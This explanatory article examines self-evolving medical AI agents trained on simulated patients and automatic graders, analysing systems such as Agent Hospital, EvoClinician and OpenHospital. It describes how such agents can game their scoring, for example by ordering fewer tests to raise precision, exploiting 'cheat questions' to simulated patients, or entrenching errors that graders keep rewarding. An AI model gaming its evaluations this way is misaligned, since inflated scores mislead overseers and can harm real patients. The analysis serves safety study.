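# Safety risks of self-evolving medical AI that learns without verified patient outcomes

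## What a self-evolving medical AI is and what it learns from

A self-evolving medical AI is a clinical AI system that produces its own learning signal and changes itself in response. Most medical software improves only when its maker collects new data, asks doctors to label it, retrains the program and releases a new version. A self-evolving system does much of this work itself by going through cases, scoring its own results, and storing or training on them. Developers want this because expert labels are scarce and expensive, and experts often disagree about the right label. But self-scoring also creates the safety problem, because if nobody checks what happened to patients, the system's scores can rise without the system getting better at medicine.

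Self-evolving medical AI is a young field. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 works on medical agents, treats clinical self-evolution as a goal not yet achieved. *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare* (2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that fully realised clinical agents with lasting memory remain rare. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) is more ambitious and presents a team of cooperating medical agents that is supposed to learn continuously without constant human supervision. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026), which describes a clinical agent that evolves from its earlier cases, states that it offers no independent proof of clinical safety.

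### Weights and scaffold

At the centre of these systems is a large language model, a program that learns the relationships between words from very large amounts of text and uses them to generate new text. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. On its own, the model only takes in and returns text. It becomes an agent when developers add code that lets it act over many steps, revising its opinion as it receives new information. A doctor agent questions patients, orders tests, diagnoses and proposes treatment. It has only indirect evidence of the disease, such as images, reports and patients' answers, so it has no direct way of knowing whether it was right.

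The scaffold, which some engineers call the "harness", is everything outside the weights that shapes the agent's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues divide it into four parts: the prompt, which holds standing instructions such as how to structure a report; the memory, which might hold earlier cases; the tools, such as a program that outlines a tumour on a scan; and the control logic, which decides what runs when.

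The scaffold can change faster than the weights. Changing the weights requires further training, which is slow and can damage abilities the model already had. A new line in the memory can affect the next patient, and an engineer can delete it just as quickly, but only if someone knows it is there and suspects a problem with it.

### Locked systems and changing ones

An educational glossary from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The glossary contrasts this with continual machine learning, in which the same input may produce a different output before and after an update. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum works towards common approaches among national regulators. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle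 Management* (2026) distinguishes models with no planned updates, models that receive discrete updates, and autonomously adaptable models that implement updates themselves. In its fullest form, self-evolving medical AI belongs to the third category.

The word "frozen" can be confusing because many designs freeze the model's weights but let its memory grow. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), the model that makes the decision stays frozen, while feedback from earlier cases becomes notes that it can consult before revising a new decision. The same patient may therefore get a different answer a few days later, even though the weights are the same. Such a system is not locked in the FDA's sense, since that definition rules out changes to the configuration as well as to the parameters. If a hospital asks its supplier only whether the model has changed,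 the supplier can truthfully say no even when the system's behavior changes every week.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025), which covers agents of all kinds, sets three conditions for self-evolution. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist and alter later behaviour, and the agent must start at least some of its learning itself. An agent that follows a correction for the rest of one conversation and then forgets it does not qualify. The survey still treats self-evolution as a spectrum, because full self-evolution with no human involvement is a goal rather than the current norm.

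### The update rule

Zhu and colleagues compress the whole process into one line:

$$A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t},\, S_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent at step $t$, including its weights and scaffold, and $A_{t+1}$ is the agent that replaces it. The term $A_{1:t}$ covers every version from the first to the current one, because a careful system keeps its old versions so that it can compare a new one against them and revert if the new one is worse. $S_t$ is the learning signal at step $t$, which the agent produces itself or extracts from its clinical surroundings. $U$ is the update procedure that produces $A_{t+1}$ from $A_{1:t}$ and $S_t$.

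$U$ can change any part of the agent. If it only adds a rule to the memory, then $A_{t+1}$ has the same weights as $A_t$ and one more rule. The signal $S_t$ can be training examples that the agent writes for itself, its judgements of its own output, or records of what happened when it acted in some environment. The formula doesn't require $S_t$ to be true of any patient, so it covers systems that learn from their own opinions as well as systems that learn from biopsy results.

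Gao and colleagues write a similar rule, but they list the trajectory, meaning the record of what the agent observed and did, separately from the feedback on it. This separation matters in medicine because the two can differ in quality. For example, a doctor agent might produce a genuine trajectory by talking to a real patient, then be graded by another language model. Gao and colleagues allow the feedback to come from the agent's own confidence or from an evaluator inside the system, and they allow the measure of success to derive from the same feedback that drives the updates. In such a system, a rising score shows that the updates are working as designed, but it doesn't show whether patients would do better.

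In a closed loop, a system's own outputs supply the feedback that changes it. *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare* describes a closed loop that changes the model's weights. The agent carries out clinical tasks and records its full trajectories. A coordinating program sends these to automatic verifiers, such as medical knowledge checkers and guideline validators, which score them and keep the good ones. A training service then adjusts the model on the trajectories that were kept, and the adjusted model is used for further clinical tasks. The same review requires a physician to adjudicate the agent's advice. This protects the patient, but it happens before the patient's outcome is known, so the physician's assessment alone cannot provide feedback on whether the advice helped.

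### Four kinds of check

What the AI learns therefore depends on where $S_t$ comes from. Zhu and colleagues identify four kinds of check that arise naturally in clinical work and order them by delay.

| Check | What it compares | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | The output with itself, such as the tumour diameter in a report with the outline drawn on the scan | Within milliseconds |
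| Conformity to templates and guidelines | The output with written rules: required fields, approved protocols, follow-up intervals | As soon as the rules run |
| Confirmation by a later test | An earlier judgement with later evidence, such as a scan reading with the pathology result | After days to months |
| Patient outcome | The whole course of decisions with readmission, response to treatment or survival | After a long delay, with other causes mixed in |

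To learn many lessons quickly, a system will rely on the signals at the top of this table, which provide the least information about benefit to the patient. A report can be internally consistent and entirely wrong. Zhu and colleagues give examples of how a system could pass the quick checks while doing poor work. It could fill every required field with boilerplate, under-report the size of lesions so that a patient's scans look stable between visits, or recommend the safest follow-up interval to everyone, however urgent the case.

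A pathology result is much stronger evidence because it comes from the patient's tissue rather than the agent's text. It can establish whether a lump was malignant, but not whether finding it led to treatment that helped. Only patient outcomes bear on that, which makes them the most relevant of the four checks, but they are also the slowest and are hard to collect. Some patients recover despite a bad decision and others die after a good one, so one patient's outcome provides little evidence about one decision. Learning from outcomes therefore requires many patients and careful comparison.

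Zhu and colleagues introduce measurement consistency, guideline conformance and patient outcomes as signals that are "abundant, computable, and aligned with clinical utility", but later warn that every computable verifier can be gamed. The warning deserves more weight. Consistency and conformance are abundant and easy to compute, and outcomes bear on utility, but none of the four checks clearly has all three properties.

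Current designs tend to favour fast feedback. The verifier in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* tests whether feedback is plausible and consistent with the evidence. This is a reasonable choice because many medical decisions can't be formally checked the way a mathematical proof can. But plausibility is weak evidence of correctness in medicine, because wrong diagnoses are often plausible.

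Simulation avoids the delay in getting real patient outcomes. A patient simulator is a program, usually a language model, that plays the patient from a written case. Researchers have already built whole simulated hospitals this way. Because a person or program can write the diagnosis into the case in advance, an automatic grader, meaning a model or rule that scores the doctor agent's work without a person, can mark the answer as quickly as a consistency check. The result or score that the simulation assigns is called a simulated outcome, and it stands in for what would happen to a real patient.

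A verified outcome is what happened to a real patient, established by follow-up and confirmed by qualified people. For a diagnosis, that confirmation should rest on what the FDA glossary calls a reference standard, the best available method for establishing the patient's true condition. A simulated outcome may agree with the verified one, but that depends on the simulator and the group of patients, and more simulation cannot show whether they agree.

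### An invented clinic

Suppose 1,000 outpatients come to a clinic because they are short of breath. Twenty of them have a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot lodged in a lung artery. The other 980 have something else, such as asthma, heart failure, anaemia or anxiety. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Twenty is the true number of embolisms, whether or not anyone diagnoses them.

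A doctor agent that never diagnosed a clot would be right about whether the patient had one in 980 of the 1,000 patients, or 98%. It would miss all 20 patients who had a clot.

One of the 20 is a woman who also has asthma. The agent concludes that her asthma has flared up, prescribes an inhaler and books a review. Her report passes the consistency check because the treatment fits the diagnosis, and it passes the template check because every field is complete. A scan of the arteries in her lungs would reveal the mistake, but the agent, having diagnosed asthma, does not order one. Her outcome could also reveal it, but she may go to another hospital's emergency department a week later, and the clinic's file will still list asthma unless someone links the two records.

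### Drift and entrenched error

Two kinds of failure can follow, and they call for different remedies.

Drift is a gradual change in the system, or in its patients and setting, that makes past test results a poor guide. Suppose the doctor agent was tested on the 1,000 patients and missed 5 of the 20 clots. Over the following year, a neighbouring hospital closes its chest clinic, sicker people start to arrive, and 60 of the next 1,000 patients have a clot. If the agent still misses a quarter of clots, it now misses 15. The agent has not changed, but the old figure of 5 missed clots per 1,000 patients is now too low. IMDRF says of medical devices in general that performance can decline as populations or clinical habits shift, even when the model stays the same.

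An entrenched error is a mistake that the loop's own feedback confirms, so further learning strengthens it. Suppose the agent saves a rule that when a breathless patient has known asthma, it should treat the asthma and skip the scan. The rule works for most of these patients. But the grader checks only whether the treatment fits the diagnosis, so it gives full marks every time, even when a woman's breathlessness is caused by a clot. The agent then retrieves the rule more often, and each use adds another apparent success to the rule's record. This can happen even if the patients are no different from the year before.

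Fresh, accurate feedback from current patients would let the agent adjust to drift. The asthma rule, however, becomes harder to correct with more rounds of the feedback that produced it, and only evidence from outside the loop can correct it. Repeating the original test also helps distinguish the two problems. The test cannot show that the clinic's patients have changed, because it contains the old patients. It can reveal the asthma rule if it includes asthmatic patients with clots and its correct answers came from scans and follow-up rather than from the grader.

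In practice, drift can become an entrenched error. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that built up a memory while its hospital used one scanner and is misled by that memory after the hospital installs another. They warn that the hospital and the agent may both change at the same time, which leaves no fixed point to measure either against. When the new scanner arrives, the outdated memory is a case of drift. It becomes an entrenched error if the grader keeps rewarding answers that rely on it.

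## How a doctor agent learns from simulated patients

Agent Hospital is a simulated hospital in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. A team at Tsinghua University in China built it so that doctor agents could practise on thousands of patients without hand-labelled cases. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a first version with 14 doctors and eight respiratory diseases. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) expanded it to 42 doctors and 339 diseases in the third and latest version of the paper, dated 17 January 2025. The team calls the learning method MedAgent-Zero. "Zero" refers to the absence of hand-labelled data and alludes to AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself.

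### How the program writes a patient

One of the patients is Kenneth Morgan, a 55-year-old man who wakes up with red, painful, blistered skin. The program first chose his disease, shingles (herpes zoster), which occurs when the chickenpox virus becomes active again years after the original infection. A language model then wrote the rest of his case to fit, using a knowledge base that the team compiled from Baidu's online health encyclopaedia. The knowledge base links shingles with being over 50, so the model made him 55. It also gave him a history of chickenpox. Next it wrote his symptoms and then his test results, including a positive test for the virus in fluid from his blisters. It was instructed to make the results definite and realistic without naming the disease. A quality control agent checked the finished case against the knowledge base.

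The program picked shingles first and then gave Morgan blisters, whereas a real doctor starts with the blisters and works towards a disease. Morgan's case therefore has one right answer, and the evidence points to it. This makes marking easy, but it also makes part of the learning circular. For example, the doctor agent diagnoses Morgan partly by using the rule that the risk of shingles rises with age. The rule is true, but the simulation would have confirmed it even if it were false, because the generator used the same rule to choose Morgan's age. If the encyclopaedia had contained the false claim that shingles mostly affects teenagers, the generator would probably have produced teenage patients, and the agent would have earned full marks for learning the mistake.

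### The consultation

Morgan describes his symptoms to a nurse agent, who sends him to dermatology, where he sees a doctor agent named Robert Thompson. The doctor agent can see Morgan's age, history and symptoms, but the program hides the name of the disease from both of them. The doctor agent has to choose a test, a diagnosis and a treatment, mostly from lists. In the 2024 version, the lists contained sixteen tests, eight diseases and three treatment plans, for mild, moderate and severe illness.

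Before answering, the agent searches its memory. The weights stay frozen, so everything it learns goes into two stores outside them: a case base of questions it answered correctly, and an experience base of rules it wrote after mistakes. A separate model turns each stored question into a long list of numbers, does the same for the new question, and the program compares two such lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

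$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The program pastes the closest matches into the agent's prompt. For Morgan, it found three patients, including Jason Huddleston, a 52-year-old with shingles who had blisters and a history of chickenpox. It also found a rule that the agent had written after mistaking shingles for chickenpox. The agent considered these with the test results and correctly diagnosed shingles.

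Cosine similarity measures how closely two descriptions resemble each other. It doesn't measure whether treatment worked for Huddleston, who, like Morgan, is fictional.

### How the program marks the answer

The program compares the agent's answer with the case file. Under the 2024 rules, a diagnosis is correct only if it names the disease in the file, a test is correct if it appears on the file's list, and a treatment is correct if the agent picks the right level of severity. If the diagnosis is wrong, the program marks the treatment wrong too. The agent never has to choose a dose or weigh a side effect in this version. In 2025, Li and colleagues still list as a limitation that their doctor agents recommend only high-level treatment plans.

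Morgan then goes home, and a language model predicts what happens to him. In the 2024 version, it bases the prediction on his symptoms, the prescribed treatment and the diagnosed disease. If he gets worse, he books another visit, and if he improves, he stays at home until he recovers. Li and colleagues consider this feedback a major advantage, because real doctors often don't find out whether a treatment helped, whereas simulated patients always report back. But a language model generates these reports from what it already associates with the treatment, so they cannot reveal that a drug works less well than textbook descriptions suggest.

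### What MedAgent-Zero stores

What enters the agent's memory depends on whether its answer matches the case file. If the answer is right, the program adds the question and answer to the case base. If it is wrong, the agent sees the correct answer, writes a rule that would have prevented the mistake, and tries the same patient again with the rule in its prompt. The program keeps the rule only if the second answer is right.

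The retry filters out useless rules, but it is a lenient test. The agent has already seen the answer when it writes the rule, so a rule that simply hints at the answer will pass. In the 2025 version, the program also tests each rule on questions drawn from medical documents, which is a stricter check.

In one example of how this can go wrong, from the 2024 paper, a patient has had throat discomfort, a dry cough and a dry mouth for two weeks. The program marks the agent's diagnosis wrong when the agent works without its memory. With its memory, the agent retrieves three similar patients, all with chronic bronchitis, and a rule stating that acute nasopharyngitis (a common cold) was the wrong answer in an earlier case and that signs of bacterial infection in the blood fitted chronic bronchitis better. The agent then diagnoses chronic bronchitis, and the program marks it correct.

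Doctors usually define chronic bronchitis as a cough that brings up phlegm for at least three months a year, two years in a row. A two-week dry cough does not meet that definition. The patient's full file may contain a longer history, but the agent learned to make the diagnosis from these symptoms and a blood test. Li and colleagues present the case as a success. It is one by the method's own standard, because the case file, the three stored patients and the retrieved rule all agree. This looks like an entrenched error, and the program will now store the case as a fourth example for the next patient with a dry cough. The team checked the generated data by hand for medical logic, so some human review was evidently not enough to prevent this.

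### What the 93% covers

The main result of the 2024 paper is that its doctor agent, using GPT-4 as the underlying model, answered 67 of 72 multiple-choice exam questions correctly, an accuracy of 93.06%. The questions come from MedQA, which includes 1,273 test questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. The simulation covered only respiratory diseases at that point, so the team used GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI language model, to select the relevant questions.

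GPT-4 alone got 62 right, and the best competing method got 66, one fewer than the agent. With only 72 questions, a score of 67 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 85% to 97%. Only part of the agent's improvement came from simulated patients. For this exam, it combined rules learned from them with records it had built by studying medical news and the Merck Manuals, a set of medical reference works. With the records alone it scored 66, so the rules added one correct answer. Li and colleagues also chose 8,000 simulated patients because the score at that point beat every competing method. Using the same 72 questions to decide when to stop and to measure the result tends to inflate the score.

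The 2025 version offers better evidence because it uses the whole MedQA test. MedAgent-Zero raised GPT-4o's score from 88.22% to 92.22%, or about 51 more correct answers, while the best competing method scored 91.52%. With o1-preview, a stronger model, the gain was only about one percentage point. People outside the loop wrote the questions and answers, so the improvement can't result from checking the agent's answers against ones the simulator generated. Part of it may still come from exam practice, because the program converts medical documents into multiple-choice questions and stores them as cases. The team also chose the hospital's departments by sorting the MedQA test questions by specialty.

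An exam score is also a poor guide to safe care. One question describes a 67-year-old man with failing memory, repeated falls, a bruise on his temple and a weak left leg, and refers to a CT scan of his head. Two competing methods answered that he probably had a subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and the skull, and that none of the four options was a suitable treatment. MedAgent-Zero chose cognitive training, the correct answer, on the basis that the man had a form of dementia. Its printed reasoning does not mention the scan. Dismissing a possible bleed in a real patient without looking at his scan would be dangerous, even if he turned out not to have a bleed.

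Li and colleagues also tested the evolved agents on 200 unseen simulated patients in each of 21 departments. Overall accuracy rose from 66.14% to 98.76% for choosing tests and from 76.98% to 95.31% for diagnosis. The same program generated both these patients and the training patients. More practice did not always help. Accuracy in cardiology dropped markedly between 12,000 and 14,000 patients, and the team suspects that the agent had stored unhelpful rules.

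### Three later designs

Later projects changed where the cases come from and how the diagnoses are marked. *MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) takes existing cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MedQA and MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital records. The doctor agent has to question the patient and request each blood pressure reading or X-ray from a "measurement agent". It stores its experience, and a language model checks whether its diagnosis matches the one in the dataset. The team checked a sample of these verdicts by hand. One of the paper's reviewers warned that self-improvement without a clinician's oversight could spread errors stored in the memory. The developers replied that they were planning a small pilot with clinicians, but they did not address the stored errors.

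He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClinician*, used 915 published case reports from ten medical journals. Their agent learns in a cycle of three stages:

1. **Diagnose.** The agent sees only the initial complaint. It asks a patient agent questions and orders tests from an examination agent, and each action has a cost. When it submits a diagnosis, a judge model compares it with the published one and gives a score from 0 to 100.
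2. **Grade.** A second model reads the transcript, the score and the total cost. It labels each question and test, for example as high-yield, inefficient or a critical error.
3. **Evolve.** A third model turns these labels into changes to the agent's prompt and memory. A useful question might become a rule such as asking every patient with a scalp lump whether it has been there since birth.

With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, the average score rose from 48.2 with a fixed prompt to 59.8, while the average cost fell from 1,380 to 1,275 units. When He and colleagues removed the grading of individual actions, the score fell to 54.6. When they told the grader to ignore cost, the score fell only to 58.6, but the cost rose to 1,510. How readily the agent orders tests therefore depends heavily on what the grader penalises, and a badly chosen penalty could teach it to skip tests that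 patients need.

The published diagnoses are real, but when the doctor agent asks about something the case report omits, the patient agent makes up an answer consistent with the true diagnosis. For example, if a report doesn't mention whether a scalp lump was present at birth, the patient agent might invent an answer that points to the right disease. The grader might then label the question high-yield, and the doctor agent would ask it of every future patient, even though it was useful because of an invented answer. He and colleagues state that their scores do not establish clinical safety, partly because of these invented details.

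The cycle also requires a known diagnosis. The doctor agent never sees the published diagnosis, but it learns from the score of a judge that does. In a clinic, the judge could not score the agent until the diagnosis was confirmed.

*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) returns to generated patients but makes them harder to diagnose by including rare diseases and combinations of two diseases. The language model DeepSeek-v3.1 wrote 12,000 patient records. One of Alibaba's Qwen models plays both the patients and the 38 doctors, who work across 19 departments and can consult each other. The simulated patients are given their symptoms but not their diagnosis, and they reveal information only when a doctor asks. After each case, the doctors compare their decisions with the patient's record and write down what they learned.

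| System | Who writes the case | Who plays the patient | Who grades | What changes | Is a real patient involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Hospital, by Li and colleagues | A language model, from a health encyclopaedia | A language model | A program that compares answers with the case file | Stored cases and rules | No |
| MedAgentSim, by Almansoori and colleagues | People, in journals, exams and hospital records that the team converted | A language model, or a person in an optional mode | A language model, with some checks by the team | Stored cases and experience | Only through past records |
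| EvoClinician, by He and colleagues | Doctors, in published case reports | A language model that fills gaps in the reports | One model scores the diagnosis and another grades each action | Prompt and memory | Only through past case reports |
| OpenHospital, by Liu and colleagues | A language model, from a medical knowledge base | A language model | Matching for tests and diagnoses, and a language model for treatment | Experience that the doctors record | No |

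All four systems learn by changing the scaffold, but others use simulated patients to change the weights. Zhu and colleagues describe DoctorAgent-RL, which adjusts its questioning strategy through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some behaviours over others. A language model plays the patient and an automatic evaluator supplies the rewards. AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, learned partly through self-play. It held simulated consultations, improved them using comments from a critic model, and then trained on the improved conversations. *MedEvoEval* (2026) is a benchmark for doctor agents that evolve through simulated cases.

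### What OpenHospital's gains measure

Liu and colleagues divided their training cases into 22 batches of about 500 patients. The doctor agents' scores rose on all three medical measures between the first batch and the last.

| Measure | First batch | Last batch | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination precision | 45.05% | 61.31% | The list of appropriate tests in the synthetic record |
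| Diagnostic accuracy | 48.11% | 57.34% | The diagnosis that DeepSeek wrote into the record |
| Treatment alignment | 58.49% | 61.52% | Treatment guidelines, as a language model applies them when scoring safety, effectiveness and personalisation |

The largest gain is in examination precision, which is the share of ordered tests that appear on the list:

$$P = \frac{|L_{\text{pred}} \cap L_{\text{gold}}|}{|L_{\text{pred}}|}$$

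Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the set of tests that the doctor ordered and $L_{\text{gold}}$ is the set in the record. The formula penalises unnecessary tests but not missing ones. If a record lists four tests, a doctor who orders five tests, three of them on the list, scores 60%, while a doctor who orders only one test from the list scores 100% despite missing the other three. The doctors could therefore have raised their precision partly by ordering fewer tests. The system also processed about 8% less text per batch. Liu and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but cutting out useful questions and tests would also reduce the amount of text.

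The improvement in diagnosis is easier to interpret because a diagnosis has to match the record exactly. But the doctor agents still misdiagnosed more than four in ten patients in the last batch. Liu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the records as a test set, but these gains were measured on the training batches. Running the same batches without learning would show how much of the rise is due to learning rather than easier patients.

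The treatment score rose by only three percentage points, and it is the hardest to trust because it depends on a language model's rating. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored the synthetic records for medical consistency and gave them an average of 4.41 out of 5. This is another internal consistency check, so it doesn't show whether the records resemble real patients.

### Why developers do without human labels

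Li and colleagues argue that a simulated hospital greatly reduces the work of labelling data. It also removes disagreement between experts about the diagnosis, because the simulation sets Morgan's diagnosis as shingles from the start. But experts often disagree because the evidence is unclear, and a generator that has to write definite test results will tend to leave out such unclear cases.

Another advantage of simulation is speed. Li and colleagues estimate that an agent can treat 10,000 simulated patients in a few days, while a human doctor might need more than two years to treat that many. Developers can also choose the patients' age, sex and diseases, which lets them give the agent plenty of practice with conditions that a single hospital rarely sees.

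Real medical data is also hard to get. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of language-model agents, notes that simulations let agents practice where access to clinical data is limited, but that success in them does not establish clinical validity. Liu and colleagues say they can share synthetic records openly because the records contain nobody's private information.

Practice on simulated patients also harms nobody. A third-party summary of *Agent Hospital* gives the danger and slowness of real-world trial and error as part of the motivation. Safety is a strong reason to start with simulation, since no real patient should have to be treated by an untrained agent. But an agent that learns a bad rule from simulated patients can still harm real patients when it later applies that rule to them.

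The claim that Agent Hospital learns without labels also needs some qualification. *MedZERO* (2026), which presents a newer self-evolving system, describes Agent Hospital as learning without labelled data, but notes that interactive medical systems still typically rely on curated datasets or fixed environments. Nobody labels Morgan's case individually, but the system still depends indirectly on human judgement, because people wrote the encyclopaedia that determines what counts as a typical case of shingles.

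Li and colleagues hope that simulation could produce superhuman AI doctors, as self-play produced a superhuman Go player. The comparison has a serious weakness. A simulated game of Go provides the same feedback as a real one because the rules determine who has won. No such rules determine whether Morgan's shingles will leave him with lasting nerve pain, so the simulated outcome is a guess.

### Where a real outcome is missing

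In Morgan's case, something generated or written in advance takes the place of a real observation at every step.

| Step | What Agent Hospital uses | What real care would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | The program's choice | A condition that a person actually has |
| Symptoms and history | Text that fits the disease | A patient's account, which may be vague or misleading |
| Test results | Text that fits the disease | Measurements, which may be inconclusive or wrong |
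| Marking the diagnosis | The disease in the file | A confirmatory test, or the later course of the illness |
| Marking the treatment | The treatment in the file | Whether the rash and pain cleared, and any side effects |
| Recovery | A language model's prediction | Follow-up, including visits to other hospitals |
| Storing a case | A match with the file | Confirmation that the diagnosis was right and the treatment helped |
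| Keeping a rule | A correct answer on the retry, and on questions from documents | Better results in later patients |
| Final evaluation | More simulated patients and exam questions | Outcomes of patients treated with and without the agent |

EvoClinician and MedAgentSim can fill some of the upper rows with information from real people, including a diagnosis that doctors made. They cannot fill the recovery row in the same way, because a past patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened if the patient had followed the agent's advice.

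## Where simulated outcomes differ from patient outcomes

A simulation can be inaccurate and still train a doctor agent to make the right decisions. If it scores every treatment ten points too high, the best treatment still scores highest, and an agent that follows the scores will choose it. Errors that favour one decision over another are dangerous because the agent can learn to make the decision with the most inflated score instead of the one that helps patients most.

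### The parts of a simulated score

A policy is a rule for handling patients, such as scanning every breathless patient who has chest pain. For a policy $a$, let $B(a)$ be the benefit to real patients, measured on the same scale as the score. Let $M(a)$ be the score that a perfect grader would give if the agent applied the policy to simulated patients. Let $S(a)$ be the score that the automatic grader actually gives. Then:

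$$S(a) = B(a) + \underbrace{[M(a)-B(a)]}_{\text{patient-simulator error}} + \underbrace{[S(a)-M(a)]}_{\text{grader error}}$$

The equation is true by definition, because $M(a)$ and $B(a)$ cancel out. It is useful because the two errors need different fixes. Patient-simulator error arises when simulated patients differ from real ones in ways that matter to the decision. Grader error arises when the grader misjudges what the agent did for the simulated patient. A better grader cannot fix patient-simulator error, nor can more realistic patients fix grader error. Developers see only $S(a)$, so they need information from outside the loop to estimate the errors.

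Let $E(a)$ be the sum of the two errors. The agent prefers policy $a$ to policy $b$ when $S(a)$ is larger than $S(b)$, which is the same as:

$$B(a)-B(b) > E(b)-E(a)$$

An error that is equal for both policies cancels out on the right-hand side. But if $b$ has a much larger error than $a$, $b$ can score higher in simulation even though $a$ is better for patients.

### Two policies for finding clots

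In the invented clinic described earlier, 20 of 1,000 breathless patients have a pulmonary embolism. Policy A scans 200 of the patients and policy B scans 50. The score awards 1 point for each clot found and subtracts 0.01 for each scan. The scan counts and score values are also invented.

In the simulation, every patient with a clot has textbook symptoms: sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in and a swollen leg. Policy B scans only patients with these symptoms and finds all 20 clots. Policy A scans the same patients and another 150 with vaguer symptoms, but finds no more clots.

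In the real clinic, 10 of the 20 patients have atypical symptoms, such as the woman whose clot looked like an asthma flare-up. Policy B finds only the 10 typical clots, while Policy A also finds 8 of the atypical ones.

| | Policy A (200 scans) | Policy B (50 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Clots found in the simulation | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated score | 20 − 2 = 18 | 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 |
| Clots found in the real clinic | 18 | 10 |
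| Real score | 18 − 2 = 16 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| Patient-simulator error | +2 | +10 |

The simulation inflates both scores, but it inflates B's by 8 points more than A's. A's real advantage is 6.5 points, so B scores 1.5 points higher in the simulation. An agent that learned from these simulated patients would scan less and, in the real clinic, miss 8 more clots per 1,000 patients.

A much smaller inaccuracy would also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose $x$ of the 20 real clots are atypical, and that policy A finds 80% of those while B finds none. A then scores $18 - 0.2x$ and B scores $19.5 - x$, so A is better once $x$ is above 1.875. If only two of the 20 clots are atypical, simulating all 20 as typical is enough to select the wrong policy, although the harm to patients is smaller. Adding a million more typical patients to the simulation would only make B's lead look more certain.

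Grader error alone can produce the same reversal. Suppose the simulated patients are realistic, but the grader also gives 1 point for a missed clot if the agent's diagnosis is plausible, such as asthma in a patient who wheezes. Policy B gains 10 points for its 10 missed clots, while A gains 2. The scores return to 19.5 for B and 18 for A, so B again scores higher.

Which policy is better for the real clinic also depends on the penalty for each scan. At 0.01 per scan, A is better. Above about 0.053, B would be better, because the total penalty for A's 150 extra scans would exceed the value of the 8 extra clots it detects. When developers choose this penalty, they also decide, deliberately or not, how many unnecessary scans one detected clot is worth, which is a medical and ethical judgement.

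### Why optimisation favours flattering errors

So far there have been only two policies. A self-evolving agent tries many and keeps what scores well, which makes the errors more important. Suppose several policies are equally good for patients, and a coin toss decides whether each one's error is +1 or −1. If a developer picks one policy at random, its expected error is zero. If the developer picks the higher scorer of two, its error is +1 three times out of four, so the expected error is +0.5. With $n$ policies, the expected error of the winner is:

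$$1 - 2^{\,1-n}$$

With ten policies, the winner's score is already 0.998 points too high on average, even though the errors average zero before selection.

Real policies also differ in how much they help patients, so choosing the highest-scoring ones favours both benefit to patients and errors that raise the score. Early on, benefit may account for most of the difference in scores, because an agent that barely asks questions has plenty of room to improve. Once it has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining difference between high scores is likely to be error. Using more cases averages out errors that vary at random from case to case, but it doesn't remove an error that always favours the same kind of decision.

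In *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a flaw that a doctor agent could easily exploit. They were building EvoPatient, which simulates patients so that human doctors can practise. Their patient agent had instructions to make the doctor ask for information, as a trained actor would. But it often gave a detailed account when a doctor asked it to describe its medical condition, which Du and colleagues call a "cheat question". A doctor agent rewarded for quick diagnosis would do well by asking this every time, but most real patients could not answer because they don't yet know what their condition is.

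Du and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the patient agent store and consult examples of good answers. On cheat questions, people with medical training preferred its answers in 86% of comparisons with a version that had only been told to reason step by step, and preferred the other version's answers in 0.2%. But Du and colleagues note that cheat questions are too varied for any set of instructions to cover, and that their agents still sometimes respond badly to unfamiliar ones. A doctor agent that keeps learning will try new questions, and the update procedure will retain any that happen to work.

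### One model in several roles

Errors become harder to detect when one family of models writes the case, plays the patient and grades the doctor. Suppose a language model associates clots too strongly with chest pain. It gives chest pain to every patient with a clot when it writes the cases, mentions the pain if asked when it plays the patient, and marks scans of patients without chest pain as unnecessary when it grades. The patient-simulator error and the grader error both favour scanning only patients with chest pain, so they add up. If the doctor agent runs on the same model, it probably starts with the same association and never tries anything that would expose it. A developer could easily mistake the agreement between these parts for evidence that the policy is correct.

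A model may also give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. Developers can avoid this by using a grader from a different model family than the doctor agent. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing chatbots that tell people how urgently they need medical care, used one Claude model to play the users and grade the chatbots. The paper argues that this doesn't bias the results for chatbots built on ChatGPT and MedGemma, because the grader is from a different family and scores the chatbots' answers, not the simulated users'.

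The defence is reasonable against favouritism, but it doesn't address shared blind spots. If Claude never plays a user who mentions heavy bleeding only in passing, then Claude as grader can't catch a chatbot overlooking it. *SIM-UT* has better protection against this. Its simulated users came from real conversations in three deployments, and local teams in Kenya, South Africa and India checked them. Those teams could notice a kind of patient that the model had left out. Even so, *SIM-UT* acknowledges that real conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

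### How simulated people differ from real ones

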